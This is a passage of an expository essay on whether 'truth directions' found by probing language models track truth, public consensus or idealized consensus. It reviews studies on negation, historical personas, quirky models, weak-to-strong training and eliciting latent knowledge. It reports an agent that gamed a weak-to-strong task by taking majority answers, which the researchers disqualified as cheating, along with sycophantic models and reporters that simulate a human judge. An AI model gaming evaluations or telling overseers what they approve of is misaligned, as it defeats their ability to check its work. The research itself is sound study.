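
The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would achieve this too, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", *L* is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Outputs of 1 and 0 give 0, but so do outputs of 0 and 1, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true".

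This probe was 4% more accurate than asking the model, on average over six models and ten question-answering data sets. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

But opinions can be consistent as well. Anyone who believes that goldfish forget things within seconds will say yes to that claim and no to its denial, so a probe that tracked their opinion would score perfectly on *L*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023):

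1. Take any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be a series of coin tosses.
2. Let the probe output *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*.
3. The first term of *L* is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0.
4. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.

Every such rule therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and minimizing *L* doesn't favor truth over any of them. The proof assumes that the probe can compute the rule from the activations, which a linear probe often can't. In practice, the method finds the most prominent consistent feature.

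Farquhar and colleagues showed that the probe need not find the truth. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to each movie review, and the probe tended to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When they added the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, the probe tended to sort the reviews by her opinion. Because Alice was often wrong about the reviews, this experiment did separate an opinion from the facts.

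### Simple statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark went back to labeled statements, which rules out features like "banana" because they don't match the labels. They acknowledged that a probe trained this way could still be tracking common belief instead of truth.

Some of their labels depended directly on opinion. They tested their probes on several data sets, one of which came from CommonClaim, a collection of statements that paid raters had marked as true or false by common knowledge. Russia annexed Sevastopol in 2014, so even the label "true" for "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" follows the view of most governments, which still count the city as Ukrainian.

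Levinstein and Herrmann raised a different problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes they trained on affirmative statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. The probes that failed included a small neural network of the kind Azaria and Mitchell had used to detect false statements. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search could classify statements poorly even when they reached a low loss.

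A probe that gives "Paris is not in France" a high score is tracking neither truth nor actual consensus, since the sentence is false and hardly anyone believes it. The probe may be tracking the association between Paris and France. A probe that handles negation correctly could be tracking either truth or consensus, because what is true and what people believe coincide for sentences like this one.

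Researchers disagree about whether the probes or the models cause these failures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute them to the models. They repeated the test on six topics with eight Llama models and four types of probe. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC exceeded 0.5 on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This count includes values only slightly better than chance, but it clearly rises with more capable models. To check that probes don't find a truth direction where none exists, they also replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. AUROC on statements about animals then fell from 1.0 to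 between 0.50 and 0.58.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failure on negated statements to the probes. When they both trained and tested a non-linear probe on negated statements, it separated true from false as well as it had on the originals. The two findings are compatible because a model's activations can encode the truth value of a negated sentence in a way that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences doesn't detect.

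The choice of layer may also explain part of the failure. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of this model and found that, up to about that layer, true and false statements differ mainly along a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 12, this direction and one that ignores negation each account for about a third of the truth-related variation, and by layer 16 the second dominates. A probe from a few layers later might have passed on more topics.

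### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Sturgeon and colleagues used statements on which the facts and the opinion of a particular time differ. Their experiment has 15 personas, of which ten are historical figures, including Thucydides, Ibn al-Haytham, Machiavelli, Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are general types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 falsehoods that the persona would have believed ("era-believed"), like the aether sentence for Darwin, and, on matching topics, 120 falsehoods that the persona would have rejected ("era-false"). None of these statements were in the truth probe's training data, which consisted of 1,600 sentences from Marks and Tegmark.

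When the model was not role-playing, the probe gave era-believed falsehoods and era-false statements nearly the same scores. If the truth direction tracked what people once believed, the era-believed falsehoods should have scored higher. In one comparison on the probe's raw scale, where higher means more likely to be true, era-believed statements averaged −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97. Statements accepted both then and now averaged +0.41.

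A modern model can pass this test fairly easily, since recent texts describe the aether as a discarded idea. Role-play makes the test harder, because a model playing Darwin will assert that the aether exists. A direction that tracked what the current speaker would say should then score the sentence as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues used several methods to make models role-play. The lightest was to describe the character at the start of the conversation. A stronger one was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on 300 answers in the character's voice. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98.4% of the time. The researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that each model's average was 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. On this scale, role-play training raised the score of falsehoods believed in the character's era by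 only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were accepted in the era and are still true scored 0.86.

For comparison, they used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The probe's scores rose by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for simple false statements such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany".

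The 0.05 and the 0.28 come from different statements, and some of those behind the 0.28 aren't purely factual. For example, the claim that Stalin was a great leader is false partly on moral grounds. Different amounts of training could also explain part of the gap. When Sturgeon and colleagues used 7,049 training examples for both methods on Llama, training the model to play Ada Lovelace raised her era's falsehoods by 0.17, and misalignment training raised its falsehoods by 0.44. That gap is still large, but on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, with 4,000 examples each, both effects were close to zero and the Lovelace effect was slightly larger.

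Training on bad medical advice changed the scores for statements about twentieth-century history, even though the history and what historians say about it stayed the same. The direction therefore reflects what the model itself accepts. This could be its representation of the facts or of what well-informed people say, since further training can distort either one.

### Standing by a claim when challenged

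Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would stand by false claims. They presented a claim as the model's own earlier statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The role-play models defended 14.2% of the false claims that people believed in the era, compared with 64.9% of the claims that were accepted then and are still true. They often withdrew the claim while staying in character. The misaligned Llama model defended 56% of the false claims in its test.

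This challenge appeals to experts, which makes it hard to separate truth from consensus. A model that deferred to today's experts would withdraw the claim about the aether and keep the true ones, as these models tended to do. Another test avoids this problem by asking a question whose answer depends on the claim. In that test, the role-play models reasoned from the false claim 34.5% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 82% of the time.

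The misaligned model defended the statements whose probe scores rose, but it also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, although their scores had hardly moved. In the role-play models, probe scores matched behavior somewhat better. The rate at which the model defended a statement rose from about 7% to 27% as the statement's probe score went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

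### Traces of the persona's beliefs

Role-play slightly affected the truth probe. It lowered the scores of most statements, but it lowered era-believed falsehoods less than era-false statements. With the character description alone, for example, era-believed statements fell by 0.91 on the raw scale at layer 30, while era-false ones fell by 1.88. At layer 56, the scores of era-believed statements rose relative to those of era-false ones for all 15 personas, both with the description and after training on 300 answers.

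If the truth direction had nothing to do with opinion, a persona's beliefs should make no difference, but part of the measured effect doesn't depend on the persona. In one version of the experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues evoked a character on Llama with 32 questions and answers about the character's life, and measured a difference of 0.88. When they replaced these with general facts about subjects such as Antarctica, the difference was still 0.33 or 0.36, depending on who wrote the facts, so more than a third of the effect appeared without any historical character. Biographical facts about the other personas gave 0.67. On Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive difference.

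The researchers trained the probe on plain text and applied it to statements inside a chat. In this format it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The Llama figures for the controls match those the paper gives for layer 30, so the layer 56 results deserve more weight than the controls.

Open character training, a deeper method, moved the scores further. Developers write a short description of a character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then train the model on self-descriptions in character. At layer 56 of Llama, this raised the scores of era-believed falsehoods by 0.201 more than those of era-false ones on the scale from 0 to 1, again for all 15 personas. The resulting models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than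 the original model did. Enough training can thus make a truth direction give higher scores to what a past population believed.

### A separate direction for past belief

The activations do contain information about past opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish era-believed falsehoods from era-false ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine similarity between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with typical values of about 0.02.

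So the second probe tells the lists apart by something other than what the truth probe measures. It is less certain that the second probe has found "what people of this era believed". The instructions for the era-believed lists specified superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while those for the era-false lists specified invented historical events, among other things. A probe could learn to tell an outdated theory from an invented event without representing anyone's opinion.

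Two probes' scores can also rise and fall together even when their directions are perpendicular, if activations that lie far along one direction tend to lie far along the other. The nearly equal truth scores of the two lists are therefore better evidence that past belief and truth are separate in this model than the angle is.

### Present expert consensus

The experiment separates truth from past consensus because the statements vary the two independently. They don't do this for truth and what experts accept today. The four main kinds of statement, with examples that would suit Darwin in 1882, are:

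| Example | Accepted then | Accepted by experts now | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species change through natural selection. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | Yes | No | No |
| Continents drift. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whales lay eggs. | No | No | No |

The last two columns are identical, so a direction for "what experts now accept" would give every statement the same score as a direction for truth. We couldn't tell the two apart using these statements, even with more personas or a better probe.

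The columns match because Sturgeon and colleagues asked for statements that people in a given era believed but that are "objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements and a later version of Claude checked them, so the labels are one language model's account of modern consensus.

Better labels would not solve this problem. We call the aether sentence false because later physicists rejected it. To separate truth from present expert consensus, researchers would need statements that present experts get wrong, and only someone who knew better than the experts could label those correctly. Physicists building a truth probe in 1882 would have faced the same problem with the aether.

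Separating truth from what the general public believes today is much easier, because experts can supply the labels. Haller and colleagues' data included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions and superstitions. Their non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on every data set, including this one. The activations thus contain information that separates correct answers from false ones, many of which people commonly believe. But Haller and colleagues also trained the probe on labeled answers from TruthfulQA. A stricter test would be to train a probe only on sentences about cities and then check how it scores the claim about goldfish.

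If a probe passed that test, the result would rule out public opinion as an explanation, but not expert opinion. The expert explanation is quite plausible for a language model, because a model has never measured the speed of light and has learned much of its physics from texts in which informed people report their conclusions.

### Statements that nobody has made before

Some true statements have probably never appeared in any text. Poulis and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." To judge this sentence, a model has to retrieve where each city is and count, rather than relying on whether people assert it.

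Truth directions did badly on such sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes reached an AUROC of almost 1 on lists of two cities, where a model only has to check whether both are in the country. On lists of five cities they reached about 0.75, even when trained on the same kind of sentence. Most of the drop came with the third city. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only about 0.6 on five-city lists. Probes also worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but much worse on sums with two or three.

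Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble computing and storing intermediate results while it reads the sentence. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that the direction stores what people have said instead of what is true. The success on sums with one operation supports their explanation, because the model seems to compute at least some truths. Under either explanation, these sentences separate truth only from how often people have made a statement, not from actual consensus. If you asked people with an atlas how many of the five cities are in Germany, they would count and agree on the right number.

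### A third signal, for "neither"

A single truth direction only distinguishes true from false, but a model may have no information about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the "neither" class, they made up names that no model could have learned about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

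Ordinary two-way probes often classified such sentences confidently as true or false, even when the researchers let them abstain. The three-way probe could identify them and carried over better to new topics. Its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. They covered an average of 1.93 independent dimensions, where 1 would mean they lay on a single line and 2 is the maximum. Shifting the activations along the "true" direction also made the model more likely to produce the correct word than a random alternative, so the model uses this information when it generates text.

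Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as insufficient support for a statement and for its negation, given what the model has learned. This label describes the model's information and isn't a third truth value, so a correspondence theorist and a follower of Peirce can both accept it. A statement about the number of birds in Rome on the day Caesar died would presumably count as "neither", whether or not there is a fact about it. Nobody can tell from the result, though, because an invented city is unfamiliar to the model, while Rome and birds are not. The signal may reflect an unfamiliar name more than a lack of evidence.

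They also point out that labels record what people know, not what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, as anyone can check on a map, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no information about where it is. If researchers still train a probe to classify the sentence as false, the probe partly learns their labeling.

Their three subjects also make it harder to separate truth from consensus, because human agreement helps to make these statements true. The statements concern which country a city is in, what a drug is "indicated" for, and which words are synonyms. Borders depend on what governments recognize, and a drug's indications depend on what medical authorities approve. "Corsage" is a synonym of "nosegay" only because English speakers use the words that way, and the statement would become false if they all changed their usage. The physical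 sciences are a better source of test statements, because no change in opinion would make something like the aether exist.

### Changing the working definition of truth

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same 16 models to test how much a truth direction depends on the researchers' definition of truth. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then, without changing the models, they relabelled the sentences about invented names as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true.

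| Statements newly counted as true | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| About well-known fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random numbers in place of activations | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The well-known fictional sentences include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a children's cartoon. Counting such sentences as true had little effect on the probe, because their activations lie far from those of factual sentences. Sentences about invented names lie much closer to factual ones, so the probe's boundary has to move further to include them.

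For statements about cities, the invented names have barely more effect than random numbers, so the boundary is stable. For word meanings, almost a third of the statements cross the boundary, so the truth direction depends heavily on how researchers treat statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Theories of truth disagree about some of those statements, such as the ones about lost facts. Researchers who labeled their training data according to different theories could get somewhat different probes for the same model. Dies and colleagues haven't tested this, and they name disputed claims and evolving facts as open questions.

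They also tried to shift the definition by prompting. The prompt gave the models 100 sentences about invented names to accept as statements, then asked whether a true statement was correct. The models stopped calling it true in 36.3% of cases for cities, 27.1% for drugs and 21.4% for word meanings. This order is the reverse of the one in the probe experiment, partly because a model can only stop calling a statement true if it did so before, and the models had recognized more of the city statements as true.

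### Typos, translations and instructions

A typo changes neither the facts nor people's opinions, so a direction that tracks either should give a misspelled sentence the same score as the original, as long as the model can still parse it. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models, using typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a poor result suggests that the activations for true and false sentences had themselves become less separable.

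AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original short statements, but it fell as the wording became less like the models' training data. The researchers estimated this likeness from the probability that a model assigned to each sentence. AUROC also fell on questions that the model could answer correctly in their normal form. Among the models that the researchers compared using the non-linear probe, it fell most steeply for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and hardly at all for Gemma-3 4B.

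Translation had an even stronger effect, although the models assigned the translated sentences probabilities no lower than those of the originals. Translation errors may explain some of this. But if the result holds for good translations, the information these probes read depends partly on English, even though neither the location of Paris nor what the French believe about it does.

An instruction can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared sentences on their own with the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?" The truth directions for the two formats had low cosine similarity, whereas directions for differently worded instructions to judge correctness were very similar. With the instruction, probes trained on arithmetic separated true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly, which they could hardly do without it, but it didn't help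 with the longer lists of cities.

A model may thus process a sentence differently when asked to assess it than when only reading it. None of the instructions in this experiment asked what people believe. Researchers could add the question "Would most people say that the following is correct?" and test it on common misconceptions, such as those about goldfish. If the direction for this question matched the direction for "Is the following correct?", there would be reason to suspect that both track opinion. If the two directions gave the misconceptions opposite scores, the model would be distinguishing what the public says from what the model itself treats as correct.

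## Can a truth direction track idealized consensus? Tests and training experiments

A direction in a model's activations that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Canada" might track what people now say (actual consensus), what they would agree on under better conditions (idealized consensus), or what is true, as far as the model has the information.

Suppose researchers test a direction on 1,000 labeled statements. The public is right about 940 and wrong about the other 60, which are popular misconceptions like the one about goldfish. Careful inquiry would settle all 1,000 correctly. A direction that perfectly follows actual consensus scores 94%, while one that perfectly follows idealized consensus or truth scores 100%. A score of 100% therefore rules out actual consensus. But no score on these statements can distinguish idealized consensus from truth, because the two coincide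 on every statement.

Real probes also make mistakes, so the overall score can mislead. A direction that tracked truth but misjudged a random 6% of the statements would score 94%, the same as a direction that tracked actual consensus. But it would get about 56 of the 60 misconceptions right, while the consensus direction would get none, so researchers should report accuracy on the misconceptions separately.

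### Statements that could separate the hypotheses

Tests on misconceptions can only rule out that a direction tracks public opinion, because researchers take the correct labels from experts. To test whether the direction also goes beyond expert opinion, researchers can use claims that experts believed when the model's training data ended but that later research overturned. If the direction gave many such claims low scores, it would be tracking more than the expert consensus in its training data.

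The test would have to include claims that survived later research, because otherwise a direction that gave every claim a low score would do well. Researchers would also have to check whether a minority had already rejected the overturned claims in print, since the direction might reflect the minority's view. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because the training texts might contain too little evidence against the old belief.

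This test can't separate idealized consensus from truth either, because the new labels also come from inquiry. To separate them, researchers need a fact that somebody knows but inquirers can't recover, which is possible in an artificial world. For example, a simulated town could have a vault with a diamond in it. A thief takes the diamond, and the program records the theft, then burns down the vault and deletes every trace that the residents could find. However long the residents investigate, they will agree that the diamond was there that night, but researchers can take the label from the program's record.

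But if a model learns only from what the residents write, its activations can't register the theft, whatever its truth direction tracks. The experimenter has to give the model some evidence that the residents lack, such as the recording from a hidden camera. The three hypotheses then predict these verdicts, provided that the model has made use of its evidence:

| Claim | Actual consensus | Idealized consensus | Truth |
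|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception | True | False | False |
| An expert belief that research overturns after the training data end | True | False | False |
| "The diamond was in the vault", in the simulated town | True | True | False |

A defender of idealized consensus could reply that ideal inquirers would have seen the hidden camera's recording too. They would then agree that the diamond was gone, and the last row would no longer separate the hypotheses. An experiment can therefore distinguish truth from idealized consensus only under particular conditions, and researchers should fix those conditions before seeing the result.

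### How could a model represent an agreement that nobody has reached?

No text records the final opinion of inquiry, so a model can't have copied it, but it could extrapolate from past corrections. Its training text describes many beliefs that people gave up, and some kinds of claim, such as folk beliefs about animals and results that nobody could replicate, were given up more often than others. A model could use these patterns to estimate whether a new claim will survive. That estimate would depend on the state of the debate, so a true claim with poor support would get a low score. Researchers could test for this with pairs of passages that describe the same facts but different debates about them.

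A model could also represent the facts that lead inquirers to correct their views. To predict what inquirers will conclude about goldfish memory, it could represent how long goldfish remember things and assume that trials will reveal this. Its representation of what inquirers will agree on would then contain a representation of the fact, and the two would match on any question that inquirers can answer.

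A score for truth and a score for idealized consensus would differ when the model also represents the inquirers' evidence as missing or misleading, as in the burnt vault. Engineers could look for this difference by changing the activations. Altering the model's representation of where the diamond is should change the truth score. Altering only its representation of what the inquirers can see should change the consensus score but not the truth score.

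If the ideal inquirers have every observation that anyone could have made, there are almost no cases where the truth differs from what they would agree on, so an experiment can hardly test which of the two a direction tracks. A follower of Peirce could say that the direction tracks the agreement and that truth is this agreement. A correspondence theorist could point out that the model computes the agreement from the facts, rather than the reverse. But the order in which a network computes things doesn't settle what truth consists in.

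### Quirky models: Alice's answers and Bob's

Researchers have not yet run the vault experiment, but several experiments train or probe a model for better answers than its current speaker or judge would give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but make systematic errors if it contains the name Bob. The errors include accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high and placing a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

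They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Here each term is an AUROC on the hard questions. The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method reached 0.79, so it recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

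Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained on Alice's answers could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output, because the two are the same in that training data. When Bob was in the prompt, probes on the middle layers mostly still indicated the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer.

The questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere are worded "Does Bob think that...", so the literal answer is whatever Bob thinks. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap towards the geographical facts, so these probes don't simply follow what the speaker believes or what would literally answer the question.

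Success in this experiment can't distinguish truth from idealized consensus, because anyone who took the time to check an atlas would agree with Alice. It doesn't rule out actual consensus either, since most people don't share Bob's errors. *MechELK* (2026) tests a newer method on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, where a good score would be evidence against the method tracking public opinion, but not against it tracking idealized consensus.

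### Weak teachers and strong students

Mallen and colleagues trained their best probes on correct labels, but people who supervise a system that knows more than they do will sometimes give it wrong labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, studied this problem with a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model could learn to imitate the small model, including its mistakes, as a human simulator imitates people.

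The student did better than its teacher. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 70%, and the same large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it language tasks. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

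Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy first rose during training, then fell as it learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, even before it had gone through all the data once.

Success means different things depending on which labels define the ceiling. Burns and colleagues also used chess puzzles, in which the rules of the game determine the best move regardless of anyone's opinion. A student that improves on its teacher there gets closer to the truth, and also to what ideal analysts would agree on. In another task, the students predicted which of ChatGPT's responses human raters preferred, and they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Recovering all of it would have made them better at predicting the approval of actual raters.

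The students' success on language tasks may also depend on actual consensus. Burns and colleagues note that their models had already learned from text in which capable people do such tasks well. When a student's answer differs from its teacher's, the student may be drawing on what better-informed people wrote. A system that knew more than any human would have no such text to draw on. It would also have learned a great deal about how people judge, so it might imitate its human teachers more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model.

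Later work describes further limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and likewise warns against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained on biased labels doesn't converge to the right answers. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their teachers when the test data differed from the training data. They got better results by letting the student learn how much weight to give each of several teachers.

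But several teachers can share a mistake. Suppose one estimates that goldfish remember a signal for 20 days and another estimates 24. If the right figure is 22, it is best to take the average. If it is 60, it is better to rely entirely on the higher estimate, though even that is far too low. The estimates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case we are in.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students that learn linearly. It constructs two worlds in which the teachers give identical labels, but the student should weight them 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the worlds, but a limited number of correct labels can. A community likewise needs evidence from outside its members' opinions to find a mistake they all share.

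In 2026, AI agents improved greatly on the methods from 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97%. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer, so the 97% reflects how well the trained model predicts approval rather than what it knows about facts.

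One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, begins by searching for what Wen and colleagues call an "unsupervised truth direction". It uses contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without human labels, but the two answers that have to be consistent are "A is better" and "B is better". The method then picks the end of the scale that agrees with the weak teacher on most examples. The result is a direction for what people prefer, although researchers use the same technique to look for truth.

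The agents' best method also worked on tasks with right and wrong answers, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It produced no significant improvement when tried on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. The researchers disqualified this as cheating. It was also literally a consensus method, and it would fail on the problems that most solvers get wrong.

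### Asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try more directly to get answers that an ideal judge would approve. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including its faults. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model was trained with. If the model has learned how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator, it may be able to work out which answers the better evaluator would approve.

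In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each evaluator had a suggestibility *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user's sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, so the most suggestible evaluators gave a higher reward for accepting a wrong sum than for rejecting it. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. Models trained with accurate descriptions of the evaluator accepted an average of 21.6% of the wrong sums. Models trained on the same rewards without descriptions accepted 47.9%, and models whose descriptions didn't match the evaluator accepted 47.6%. Results with accurate descriptions varied widely between runs. Three of the nine models never learned to use the description and remained about as sycophantic as before.

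The model also had to extrapolate less than the idea of an ideal evaluator suggests. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earned more than accepting it, so training already rewarded correct verdicts throughout the lower half of the range. The model only had to continue what it had learned there.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the viewpoint in the prompt. When they asked the model for "UNBIASED" answers, a Claude model rated 64.8% as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without viewpoint labels and 82.0% before fine-tuning. The labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop in even-handedness. Another Claude model had written the training articles, so the grader may have favored a familiar style.

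Even-handedness depends on what fair-minded people would accept, so success in the political experiment would show that the model tracks idealized approval. In arithmetic, an ideal evaluator approves exactly the correct verdicts, so success could mean that the model tracks either idealized approval or truth. To tell these apart, the prompt would have to describe an evaluator who is careful and impartial but can still be wrong. An evaluator like this who has seen only the vault's footage will approve "The diamond is in the vault" after the theft, and if the method works, the model will give the human simulator's answer.

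Developers could instead describe "an evaluator who knows where the diamond is", but they could only train the model with such an evaluator on nights when they knew where the diamond was themselves. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues implies that perfect answers on those nights wouldn't guarantee true answers on other nights.

Harris and colleagues measured the models' answers but not their activations. A next step would be to train a truth probe on such a model and apply it to the same wrong sum under different descriptions of the evaluator. If the model's answer changed with the description while the probe's score stayed low, the direction wouldn't be tracking the approval of whichever evaluator the prompt describes. If the score rose when the evaluator was described as more suggestible, that would mean approval affects the direction.

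### Why a better judge may not be enough

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center examined the idea of improving the judge. Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. If the builder proposes a better judge, the breaker describes an attack that the judge wouldn't understand, like the one through the transistors, and a reporter that simulates the judge.

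The builder can propose that AI assistants keep improving human science until people understand everything the predictor represents. The breaker answers that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring it through science. Training changes the network's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone can follow the change, while science has to proceed by steps that people understand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train. If so, developers with a realistic budget would have to stop before their assistants had explained everything the predictor represents.

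The builder could then skip the explanations and have developers search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. People would then adopt that change. But the best picture for predicting footage may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the footage extremely well, but they couldn't tell the owner whether her diamond was safe without translating the new picture back into her words. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognize the right translation once they saw it, but want a method that would identify it in every case.

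This is also a problem for Peirce's hope that inquirers will eventually agree on the answer to any clear question. If inquiry replaces the concepts used to ask a question, inquirers may agree about everything they observe and still have no answer to it.

The center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, some of which tried to favor the direct translator without improving the judge. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one family of these, which starts from two worlds with the same footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. Only a direct translator's answers would differ between the two worlds, so developers could reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a human would consider possible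 after watching the footage. Its answers would then vary without depending on where the diamond is.

### Letting amplified humans examine the predictor

One of the proposals in Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* improves both the judge's reasoning and the judge's evidence as far as possible. To answer a question *X*, the reporter computes

*P*_H(*X* | *T*),

where *T* is the complete record of the predictor's computation, including the observations it received, and *P*_H stands for the probabilities that people would reach by perfect reasoning from their own view of the world. In effect, the reporter gives the answer that amplified humans would give after examining the predictor for as long as they liked.

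This is a version of idealized consensus that specifies what the ideal inquirers understand and what evidence they have. Their evidence includes the predictor's activations, so even the burnt vault doesn't have to mislead them.

Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it amounts to applying the best human thinking to the problem without specifying what that thinking is. He still argues that no reporter we could trust would do better. If the amplified humans had any reason to expect better answers from a rival reporter, they would already have used those answers in forming their own. If they had no such reason after unlimited thought, we would have no reason to rely on the rival either, and as far as we could tell, any correct answers it gave would be luck.

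The argument is convincing about trust, but it doesn't make idealized consensus the same as truth. Suppose the proposed reporter and a rival disagree about the diamond on 100 nights, and each time the amplified humans are 90% sure the rival is wrong. They are right to reject its answer every time. But if their probabilities are accurate, the rival is correct on about ten of those nights, and on those nights ideal inquirers would agree on something false.

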